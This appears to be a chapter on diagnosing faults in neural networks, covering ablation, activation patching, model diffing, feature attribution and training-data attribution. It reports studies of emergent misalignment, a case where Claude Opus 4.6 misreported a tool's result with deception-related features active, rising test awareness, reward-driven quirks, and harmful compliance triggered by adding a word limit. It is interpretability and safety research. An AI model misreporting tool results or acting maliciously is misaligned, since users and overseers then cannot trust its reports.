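Ablation means disabling a component, usually by overwriting its activation, and the result depends on the replacement value. In the hand-built XOR network, the first hidden unit counts the ones in the input, so its activation is 1 for the input 0, 1. Replacing this activation with 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, which makes the unit look essential. Many researchers instead use the unit's average activation, a method called mean ablation. The average over the four possible inputs is also 1, so the output doesn't change and the unit looks irrelevant. Resample ablation uses the activation from a randomly drawn input, so the result depends on the draw.

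Activation patching takes the replacement from a second run that the engineer picks for comparison. Suppose the question is why the network returns 1 for the input 0, 1 but 0 for 1, 1, and any output above 0.5 counts as a 1. The hidden activations are 1 and 0 in the first run, and 2 and 1 in the second. Copying the second unit's activation from the run on 1, 1 into the run on 0, 1 gives 1 − 2 × 1, or −1, so the answer flips to 0. Copying the first unit's activation gives 2, and the answer stays at 1. The second unit therefore carries the difference between the two answers. (The intact network never outputs −1 or 2, however, and patches that push a network into unfamiliar states can mislead.)

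Nobody knows what a hidden activation should have been. Patching partly avoids this problem because the engineer only needs a similar run that produced the correct output.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) looked for the neurons behind true-or-false verdicts in four open language models. They asked each model to judge pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single fact. Giving one neuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct the activation it had on the partner statement removed 52.7% of the model's margin between the right and wrong verdicts. In each of the other three models, two neurons together accounted for 54% to 57% of the margin. This is precise localisation for models with billions of weights, but it required carefully matched pairs and a question with only two answers.

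### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

When a program that used to work fails, programmers often start with a diff, a list of the lines that changed between the working version and the broken one. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, also leaves two versions to compare. In model diffing, researchers compare the activity of features in the two versions. A list of changed weights would be little help, since fine-tuning can alter nearly every weight slightly.

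Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used it to study emergent misalignment, in which a narrow flaw spreads into broadly malicious behavior. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice about a single subject, such as car maintenance. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the fine-tuned model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

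Wang and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts and used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split the activations into 2.1 million features. The researchers ranked these features by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning. They kept the top 1,000 and steered the original model with each one by adding the feature's direction to the model's activations. They then selected the ten features that produced the most misaligned answers while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%.

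The feature with the strongest control over misalignment ranked only tenth by increase in activation after fine-tuning, so comparing activations isn't enough to identify the cause. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls it the "misaligned persona" and reports that it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as fictional villains. Adding the feature made the original model misbehave. Subtracting it almost completely suppressed the misbehaviour of a model fine-tuned on insecure code, but not that of one fine-tuned on bad legal advice, so it can't be the whole cause in every case. Steering is also crude, because at strengths high enough to cause misalignment, some answers became incoherent or broke off.

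OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the 1,000 features whose activation fell the most, because checking only for increases could miss a lost safeguard, as a diff without deletions would miss a removed safety check. The feature that fell the most is most active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Restoring this "assistant persona" feature brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with almost no incoherence. Yet suppressing many of the features that could restore good behaviour caused little bad behaviour in the original model. OpenAI concludes that these features protect against misalignment, while the misaligned persona features drive it. An engineer can therefore intervene on at least these two kinds of feature. Retraining on a small number of good answers also works, and doesn't require knowing about either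 kind.

Model diffing can also be part of a routine review. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes comparing several checkpoints (versions saved during training). Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy had become more active on honesty tests, as the developers intended. An earlier comparison of the same kind revealed a sharp rise in Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested.

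Unlike a code diff, which shows every change, these comparisons show only changes that the SAE's dictionary can express. Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on the model as it was before fine-tuning.

### Estimating two million ablations at once

Model diffing needs an earlier version of the model without the fault, and it selects features that changed, whether or not they affect the output. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) instead selects features by their estimated effect on the output. Attribution uses gradients to estimate how much less likely the unwanted text would become if each feature were ablated. Measuring this directly would take a separate run for each of about two million features.

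Take a prompt and the completion (the model's reply) that an engineer wants to explain. The loss L is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to this completion, so a higher loss means a less likely completion. Let *a* be the activations at one token of the prompt, ā the average activations over many prompts, and *d* the feature's direction, with length 1. The product *a*·*d* measures how strongly the activations point in that direction. Mean ablation sets it to its average value and records the change in loss:

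```
ΔL = L(a·d replaced by ā·d) - L(a·d)
```

Now let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. Moving the activations a short distance *h* along *d* changes the loss by about (*g*·*d*)*h*. Ablation moves them from *a*·*d* to ā·*d*, so *h* is −(*a* − ā)·*d*. Substituting this gives the attribution, δ:

```
ΔL ≈ δ = -(g·d)((a - ā)·d)
```

One gradient calculation gives *g* for every feature, and calculating each feature's δ then takes only multiplication. Suppose *g*·*d* is −0.8, so strengthening the feature would lower the loss, and (*a* − ā)·*d* is 2.5, so the feature is well above its average. Then δ = −(−0.8)(2.5) = 2.0. Removing the feature should raise the loss by about 2.0 and multiply the completion's probability by e^−2.0, or about 0.14. A completion with a 50% chance would drop to about 7%.

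Attribution is zero if either factor is zero. In the ranger's sound network, snow may be strongly active, but the gradient along its direction is zero, so its attribution is zero. A feature that would have a large effect but is at its average activation also scores zero, because it could have caused the completion but didn't. For the same reason, Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using completions that the model itself wrote rather than text from another source.

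The formula treats the loss as a straight line between the actual and average values, which can be badly wrong. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and a feature gives one of them a score lead of 5, which corresponds to a probability of 99.3%. Removing the feature would leave the answers level at 50% and raise the loss by 0.69. But the loss is almost flat at 99.3%, with a gradient of only −0.0067, so the formula gives an increase of about 0.03, which makes the feature that decided the answer look trivial. One remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two values, but this takes more computation.

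### One feature behind two kinds of bad answer

A prompt activates many features unrelated to the fault. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore sampled good and bad completions of the same prompts, subtracted the good completion's attribution from the bad one's, and averaged the differences over many pairs. Attribution shared by the two completions tended to cancel out.

The researchers first studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. From 35 pairs of completions, they selected the 100 features with the largest attribution difference. Many of these had directions close to those of words like "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent". The second model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. For this model, they selected the top 100 features from 148 pairs. In both cases, they then steered with each feature,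 both by suppressing it in the faulty model and by adding it to a separate model without the fault, and had GPT-5 grade the new completions.

For comparison, Dupre la Tour and Mossing selected another 100 features by activation difference, as in model diffing. For both faults, more of the features selected by attribution could steer a model towards or away from the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger. This makes sense because fine-tuning on health information presumably changes many features that play no part in malicious answers. Attribution gives those features a low score unless they also make the bad completion more likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect selection by activation difference to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, because more changes at once.

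The same feature ranked first in both studies. It also induced both faults most strongly, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. GPT-5 described the texts that most activated the feature as long political arguments, but described the completions produced by steering with it as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". The feature was named "provocative". It would have been hard to guess from the outputs that excessive agreement and malice shared a component.

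Adding a feature to a healthy model shows what the feature can do, but not necessarily what it did in the faulty model. Suppressing the feature in the faulty model is the better test of a diagnosis, though it doesn't explain why the feature became active.

### The tool that returned 492

Attribution can also link features to each other. An attribution graph covers one output on one prompt. It estimates which features contributed to that output, which earlier features contributed to those, and so on back to the prompt. This is similar to how a programmer traces a wrong value back through the lines that computed it.

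Anthropic used an interpretability method to investigate a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's result and its activations had seemed to suggest deception. A user asked the model to run code to solve an arithmetic problem. The tool was rigged to return 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491. Anthropic had already noticed in automated tests that the model sometimes misreported surprising tool results. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) said that tool outputs were hidden from the user for security reasons, but it also told the model to report results accurately.

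The first features found had labels about bugs and deception. A model that lies about its tools would be a serious problem, and someone relying on those labels might have stopped investigating at that point.

The attribution graph gave a more mundane explanation. Two mechanisms competed to determine the answer, both using attention, the operation by which a transformer brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. One drew on the tool's result, where a feature for "ends in 92" was active. The other drew on the user's question, where a feature for "ends in 91" was active because the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The second had more influence, so the model wrote 491.

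Deception-related features did become active, but on tokens after the model gave the corrected answer. At the token after "491", a tool that describes activations in English produced "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When Anthropic had the model write the user's next message, it wrote replies such as "hmm, are you sure?" Anthropic concluded that the model had by then recognised the discrepancy and represented its own behaviour as misleading, even deceptive.

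The timing alone counts against those later features as the cause, because later tokens in a transformer can't influence earlier ones. The graph's attribution of the output to the earlier calculation is still an estimate from gradients. A more direct test would be to suppress "ends in 91" and see whether the model then reports 492, but neither account of the case describes such a test.

The distinction affects the repair. If the model had planned to deceive the user, an engineer would worry about its behaviour in every setting. If it gives its own arithmetic too much weight, the engineer might train it on cases where a tool's result differs from its own. Even under the second diagnosis, the model was at fault because it misreported what the tool returned, although 491 is the right answer.

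The same method explained why Opus 4.6, during training, repeatedly calculated the area of a triangle correctly as 24 and then wrote 48. An attribution graph traced the "48" to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem, which suggested that the model had memorised the wrong answer.

### Components that seem to step in

When researchers disable one part of a neural network, other parts sometimes appear to compensate, unlike the remaining lines of the marks program when a programmer deletes one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer in a language model, another increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for individual attention heads, the separate units within such a layer, across ordinary text. The compensation was imperfect and noisy, but enough to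 make an important head look less important than it was. This is the opposite of the Donkey Kong error, in which damage to a general-purpose part makes it look specialised.

Models never lose a layer in normal use, so training would have little reason to prepare them for it, and Ahmad and colleagues argue that it doesn't. In their account, the parts that seem to compensate for a deleted component are counterweights that were already opposing it. Suppose the main component adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and a counterweight subtracts 40% of whatever the main component adds, for a total of 6. Deleting the main component lowers the score by 6, not 10, because the counterweight's contribution rises from −4 to 0. That rise looks like compensation, but the counterweight is still subtracting 40% of what the main component adds, which is now zero.

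To test this, they varied the main component's signal gradually:

```
E(λ) = own + γλ
```

E is another component's contribution to the verdict. The dose λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the main component carries no information about whether the statement is true, and −1 when its signal is reversed. In the example above, own is 0 and γ is −4. Ahmad and colleagues found that E changes in a straight line with λ, whereas the contribution of a backup that switches on after damage should stay flat until the signal has dropped far enough, and then rise. They fitted each line to three doses and predicted two others with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. Of the 81 components they tested, 52 behaved as counterweights and 16 passed the main signal on.

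This is good evidence against an emergency backup, at least for true-or-false verdicts read from a single token, the only task tested on all four models. It also explains why ablation studies disagree. Zero, mean and resample ablation apply different doses, which vary between prompts in ways the experimenter doesn't choose.

For debugging, it is safer to report how the output changes over a range of intervention strengths. But *The Hydra Effect* raises the question of whether an output should be attributed to the component that affects it in the intact network or to the parts that would compensate if that component were lost, and better measurement won't settle this.

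### Eighty-five circuits for XOR

Two competent programmers would agree that the fault in the marks program is the "- 1", but interpretability researchers could competently study the same network, follow the same rules and still reach incompatible explanations.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network that computes XOR using two hidden layers of three units each. The network is small enough to try every circuit, so they ran each one with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, without contradicting the activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. For example, one can compute XOR as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without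 the first". The usual tests couldn't establish which of many such procedures this network used.

Researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and swapped activations to search for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so the search didn't show which algorithm the network used.

As the width of the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so the problem may be smaller in large models, which have to fit many tasks into the same weights. But *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that a single task in a large language model can also have several circuits with little overlap, each able to support the task and active during normal operation.

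Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation does not need to be unique as long as it predicts what the model will do and lets people control it. Much of this holds for debugging. If changing a circuit removes the failure, on new inputs as well as old ones, the repair works, even if 84 other circuits would have passed the same test. But stopping before testing the repair is risky, because a circuit that reproduces a failure when it runs alone may be one of several producing it in the full network, and repairing that circuit could leave the others in place.

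### Patches that open an unused path

A successful patch can also be misleading. Features are often directions that combine many units, so researchers patch directions as well as single activations. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how patching a direction that combines two others can produce a convincing effect even when neither of the two plays a part in the behaviour.

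Suppose a layer of the ranger's network has two activations. The first is 1 for snow and −1 for grass, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second would push the output towards "wolf" if it rose, but it is 0 for every photograph. Snowy photographs therefore give (1, 0) and grassy ones (−1, 0). An engineer now patches the diagonal direction, which combines the two activations equally, from a snowy photograph into a grassy one. To give the grassy photograph the snowy one's value along the diagonal, the patch adds (1, 1), which makes its activations (0, 1). Raising the second activation shifts the output towards "wolf", and the engineer wrongly concludes that the network relies on snow. The patch turned a real difference in the unused activation into a change in the second activation that no photograph produces.

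Patching each activation separately would reveal the mistake here. Replacing the first does not affect the output, and replacing the second changes nothing because it is 0 in both photographs. But in a real layer with thousands of dimensions, nobody knows in advance which directions to separate.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the formal definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations most people would find intuitive and desirable. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how the critics trained and evaluated the method. The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. A direction that reliably changes the output is useful for control even if the network never uses it that way, but it is much less useful for diagnosis. The engineer in the example would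 search the training data for snow even though the network had learned to ignore snow.

### Training a network for the debugger

Programmers often make a debug build, in which the compiler skips optimisations that would make the running program hard to follow. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to neural networks in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They train small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remains. Each neuron then has few connections, so a single computation is less likely to be spread over many neurons.

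OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), which gives easier debugging as one of its aims, studies models in which most weights are zero. On 20 simple tasks, the smallest circuit that performed well was about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in an ordinary, "dense" model with comparable overall performance. One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One early neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It still works when every other node in the model is fixed at its average, and removing it severely damages performance.

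Studying another circuit revealed a fault before anyone had reported a failure. The circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long nested list would dilute the signal until the model closed it with one bracket, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Testing the model's output on long lists would also have caught the fault, but the researchers knew to run that test because they understood the circuit.

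*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that many of the nonzero ones have an understandable role of their own, unlike weights in dense models, so a weight in these sparse networks is a little more like a line of code.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the leading models. The team explained three circuits by hand, and each took about a day of a researcher's work, even though they had picked circuits that looked simple.

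A debug build is compiled from the same source as the original program, but a sparse network trained from scratch is a different network and may not have the same faults as the original. To connect the two networks, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

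Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of a transformer to predict the next step in short formal proofs, then compared their circuits. The two versions seemed to use many of the same attention heads. But many heads had tied scores, and when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. The connections between components overlapped little, sometimes barely more than expected by chance. So an engineer who finds a fault in a sparse model still has to test for it in the dense one, as Gao and colleagues did with the long lists.

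## Tracing a fault back to the training data or reward

Finding the component that causes a failure doesn't explain why the network has that component. In the marks program, the search could stop at "- 1", because a programmer typed it and can delete it. A neural network's weights come from training, so a mechanism that an engineer finds inside is usually an intermediate cause, with an earlier one somewhere in the training pipeline. The XOR network had a working mechanism for computing "or", but it was trained on a mistyped label, and that label needed fixing.

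If an engineer fixes a fault by editing the weights but leaves the bad label in the training data, the next version of the model will probably have the same fault, because developers often reuse much of the data. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described investigations that traced odd behaviour to the training pipeline. Interpretability helped a good deal in one of these investigations and not at all in another.

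### English questions, Russian answers

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one example from Anthropic, the model answered in Russian to a user who was awake at 3 AM, in despair, drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room.

The model replied in Russian to a message in English, a failure anyone could notice without special tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" in the message with "champagne", and the reply was still in Russian, so the word was not necessary for the failure. This was an ordinary output test that anyone with access to the model could have run. Interpretability tools found signs of Russian before the message mentioned vodka. At the word "next", where the user mentions the next room, a tool that describes activations in English produced "the text opens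 with Russian", and a sparse autoencoder feature for Russia became active. At "sitting", still before "vodka", the first tool described the message as broken English, "likely translated from Russian".

In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model wrote any of it. They almost never mentioned other foreign languages, which is reassuring because these descriptions contain many invented details.

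The readings made the behaviour harder to explain, because they suggested that the model was guessing a user's native language from very little evidence and then sticking to the guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuning data contained foreign prompts translated into English but paired with responses mistakenly left untranslated. In such pairs, slightly odd English predicts a Russian response, so a network can lower its loss by learning to spot it. They later found training data of this kind.

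The network had therefore learned the fault from its training data. An engineer could have suppressed the "Russian" representation, but the malformed pairs would have remained in the dataset. Anthropic doesn't report retraining a model without those pairs, which would have been the conclusive test of whether they caused the fault.

The readings narrowed the search by suggesting that the prompts in the bad pairs were translations. Without the readings, a language detector could still have listed every training example with an English prompt and a response in another language, and a Russian reply to an English prompt is a strong reason to try this. But the list would also contain legitimate translation exercises and language lessons, perhaps a great many.

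### The triangle with two areas

When Opus 4.6 calculated the triangle's area as 24 but reported 48, the main clue came from the labels. The model's written reasoning includes a complaint that it keeps writing 48 by accident and a suggestion that a demon has possessed it. It then derives 24 again but gives 48 as its final answer. Anthropic noticed this behavior, which it calls "answer thrashing", while reviewing transcripts from training.

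For a mathematics problem, the training program typically compares the model's final answer with a stored one and gives a higher reward if they match. Here the stored answer was wrong, which anyone can check by working out the triangle's area, so training had given the wrong answer, 48, a higher reward than the correct one, 24. Anthropic often found a wrong label behind episodes of answer thrashing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that wrong labels were already the suspected cause before they looked at descriptions of the model's activations.

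The label check shows that training could have taught the model to write 48, but not that this is what happened in the transcript. The model might instead have made a mistake in the last line of its algebra. The attribution graph helps to rule that out, because the "say 48" feature it led back to was active before the model had written any algebra. A description of an activation from the problem statement likewise included the words "the standard answer is 48". The 48 came from memory, which also explains why repeating the calculation and getting 24 again didn't remove it.

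That is a better explanation than the label check alone could provide, but the repair is still to correct the stored answer. Suppressing the "say 48" feature might fix the model's answer to this triangle problem but spoil its answer to another problem where 48 is correct. The label check is also easier to repeat at scale. A developer could flag every problem where the model's working keeps disagreeing with the stored answer, and have someone check those labels first.

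### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that did not examine a model's activations. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked OpenAI to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

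With GPT-5.4, the creatures became more common still. OpenAI divided ChatGPT's traffic by the personality that users had selected and found that "Nerdy", an option that instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives its rate relative to the average:

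```
Nerdy responses:      66.7 / 2.5   = 26.7
all other responses:  33.3 / 97.5  = 0.342
ratio:                26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78
```

Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. The model's instructions asked for playful language, which could explain some of the difference. But goblin mentions were increasing from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them.

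During reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs for the same task and receives a reward for each. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. Keeping the task the same is important, because a request for a fantasy story might attract both goblins and high scores. One reward stood out: the one meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures. (The figure counts datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was.)

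This explained the goblins in Nerdy responses but not those in other responses, because OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. OpenAI therefore tracked goblin mentions during training with and without those instructions and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the instructions tripled from 2% to 6%, the rate without them might triple from 0.02% to 0.06%. Reinforcement learning had changed weights that also affect the model's responses without the Nerdy instructions.

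OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then made the problem worse. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. Developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given responses. A model fine-tuned on answers that mention goblins produces more of them, and some of those can end up in the next round of examples. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

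Because of the loop, the fault was now in both the reward and the training data, and removing the reward would leave the mentions of goblins already in the data. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so these changes came too late for it. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions.

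OpenAI inferred the cause from comparisons and doesn't report training two models that differed only in the reward. Still, interpretability probably wouldn't have found the cause sooner. A goblin feature would presumably be active whenever the model was about to write about goblins, so finding it would only reveal the symptom again. The useful evidence was in the traffic logs and the reward scores, which aren't part of the network.

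### Alice, Bob and the missing photographs

In *EIS II*, part of a series on interpretability for engineers, Stephen Casper tells a parable about a real failure. In 2015, users found that one of Google's image recognition services often labelled Black people as gorillas. In the parable, two researchers try to fix it. Alice, a brilliant interpretability researcher, finds the neurons and weights involved in detecting human and gorilla faces, and supports her explanation with five kinds of evidence. But when a colleague edits the model based on her findings, it starts labelling many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training photographs and notices that very few show Black people. Google adds more of these photographs and retrains the model, which mostly solves the problem without side effects.

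Casper concludes that engineers should judge interpretability by the same standard as any other way of learning about a model, including looking at its data.

Casper decided how the parable would end, so it can't show how often Bob's approach wins, although the shortage of photographs was real. Casper also allows that work like Alice's may lead to useful insights later. A commenter pointed out that Google's actual solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla, which required neither Alice's approach nor Bob's. But the fault in the parable would be hard to diagnose from inside the network, because Alice can study how it handles the faces it learned from but won't find a neuron that represents the missing photographs.

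### Estimating the effect of one example

Bob could see the problem by looking through the photographs. Developers of language models may have billions of documents, so researchers have tried to calculate which ones are responsible for an output. This is called training-data attribution. Anthropic frames it as a counterfactual question about what would happen if the training set contained an extra copy of a given example. One could answer by retraining the model for every example, but nobody could afford that for a large model. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought from statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate the answer from a single trained network. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, use this version of the formula:

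```
influence(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)
```

Here z is a training example and q is the query, the output that an engineer wants to explain. The vectors g(z) and g(q) are the gradients of their losses with respect to all the weights at the end of training. The Hessian, H, is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how quickly the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights move. Dividing H⁻¹g(z) by the number of training examples estimates how the weights would shift if z were removed, and multiplying by g(q) converts that shift into an estimated change in the loss on q. A positive influence means that the query would become less likely without z.

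In a simple example, a model has a single weight *w*, which it predicts for every case, and its loss is half the squared error. If 100 training examples have an average of 5, training sets *w* to 5. The gradient is 5 − 6, or −1, for a query with the value 6, and −4 for a training example with the value 9. Because the Hessian is 1, the influence is the product of these gradients, 4, so removing the 9 should raise the loss on the query by about 4/100, or 0.04. Retraining without it moves *w* to 4.96 and raises the loss by 0.041. An example with the value 1 has an influence of −4 because it pulls *w* away from 6.

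Large networks violate most of the assumptions behind this formula. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so with a billion weights it would have 10^18 entries, making it far too large to invert. It may not have an inverse at all. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (2026) describes the Hessian of a neural network as singular, which means it can't be inverted. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. Sindlinger and colleagues add that the standard ways of making the Hessian invertible change what the formula estimates.

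Even knowing exactly how removing one training example would change the model might not help trace a fault. The effect depends heavily on the randomness of retraining, and it can be small even when a group of examples has a large effect together. If a model learned to mention goblins from 1,000 similar examples, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, since the other 999 would remain.

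Researchers therefore use approximations. The crudest drops the Hessian and checks whether the two gradients point the same way. According to *Explaining undesirable model behavior*, better approximations let researchers apply influence functions in 2023 to models with up to 52 billion weights. The Bayesian method avoids the Hessian by averaging over many weight settings near the trained one, but has so far scaled only to about 3 billion weights and 50 million tokens of data.

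Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions correctly identify the training sentences that teach a model a grammatical construction or a fact. They removed every sentence with a certain property from a training corpus, such as those that used a particular construction or linked Warsaw to Poland. They trained one model with these sentences and one without, to confirm that the sentences had taught the model the construction or the fact. They then checked whether influence functions ranked the same sentences highly. On average, the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they didn't always have the property, and the results varied with the property, the size of the model and the approximation.

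Other tests of influence methods have had less favorable results. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study in which keyword search was better than an influence method at finding texts that state a given fact. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions performed consistently poorly in most settings. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when developers remove or reweight the data.

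Tracing a fault is harder still in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training examples as it trains. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) used a bonus reward to strengthen a model's habit of answering one nonsense word with another, so the responsible outputs were known. Attribution methods found the right training steps more than four times as often as chance. Ranking the steps by gradient size, without any reference to the habit, also did this, and it matched or beat the best method on two of three training runs. In this kind of training, a step has a large gradient when the outputs being compared received different rewards, and the bonus created such differences. The methods had mostly found the steps where the model learned something. When Nautiyal tried to identify individual outputs, the results changed from run to run.

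### Searching the data through the model

Interpretability can also help with the search through the training data. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied OLMo 2, a language model with published training data. After supervised fine-tuning, its developers trained it further on 378,341 pairs of responses, each with one response marked as preferred and the other as rejected. To find out what this stage had changed, Xiao and Aranguri ran prompts from real users through the versions of the model from before and after it. They represented each change in behaviour as a direction in activation space, then grouped the changes with the training pairs that pointed in the same direction.

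One group revealed a failure that nobody had been looking for. The model refused harmful requests that came alone, but sometimes complied when the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". It gave harmful answers to these combined prompts 7.6% of the time. To find the cause, Xiao and Aranguri took the average activations for the preferred response in each preference pair and subtracted those for the rejected one. The difference approximates the direction in which training on that pair pushes the model. They ranked the pairs by how closely this direction matched the change in activations from a harmless answer to a harmful one. The top-ranked pairs had harmful requests where the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused. These were labelling mistakes by GPT-4o, which had graded the responses when the dataset was built.

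Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and retraining cut the rate of harmful answers to 2.9%, while removing 30,000 random pairs left it at 6.7%. Swapping the two labels in the highest-ranked pairs cut the rate to 1.7%, but swapping labels in random pairs also lowered it to 5.0%, so not all of that improvement came from choosing the highest-ranked pairs.

Ranking the dataset this way cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for having a language model read everything. But when Xiao and Aranguri removed only 3,000 pairs, both of the more expensive methods did better. The responses had come from 20 language models, a few of which were heavily over-represented among the worst pairs. Dropping everything from four of them cut the harmful answers to 1.2%, the largest reduction.

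Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* applies a similar idea before training, by running a preference dataset through a model to see which concepts the preferred responses would strengthen. In about 260,000 pairs, Goodfire found a cluster of fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The preferred responses described the scene in vivid detail and the rejected ones were refusals, a pattern developers would be unlikely to think to test for. Goodfire sells the tool, but it also reports cases where the tool found a problem and could only partly fix it, such as data that taught models to invent web links.

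Sometimes a fault doesn't come from a small set of bad examples. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned a newer OLMo model on a sample of its own data and tried to remove habits such as telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples using gradients, activations, probes and a language model that read each one. For most habits, removing the top 10% and retraining worked no better than removing a random 10%, even though only about 0.2% of the documents contained wording like "your feelings are valid". Deleting every bold marker from the data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text. The main exception was refusing harmful requests.

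Several of the habits also appeared when Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems. Their best guess is that the model had already learned to act like a chatbot, including these habits, at an earlier stage, and that almost any fine-tuning brings this out. They used only about 1% of the fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning on all of it may work differently. But if they are right, the influential examples are in a different dataset from the one they searched.

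### When to look inside

Data analysis is quicker when the failure suggests what to search for. "Goblin" is an ideal search term, and a stored answer is easy to compare with a correct one. The search can also start from the model's outputs. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that finds such failures by generating hundreds of prompts, scoring the replies, and writing more prompts with the features that led to bad ones. A second tool looks for the same features in the training data. Neither tool examines activations. Murray and colleagues traced several failures of the open model Tülu 3 to patterns in the data that its developers hadn't noticed, such as a narrow set of examples representing a broad concept.

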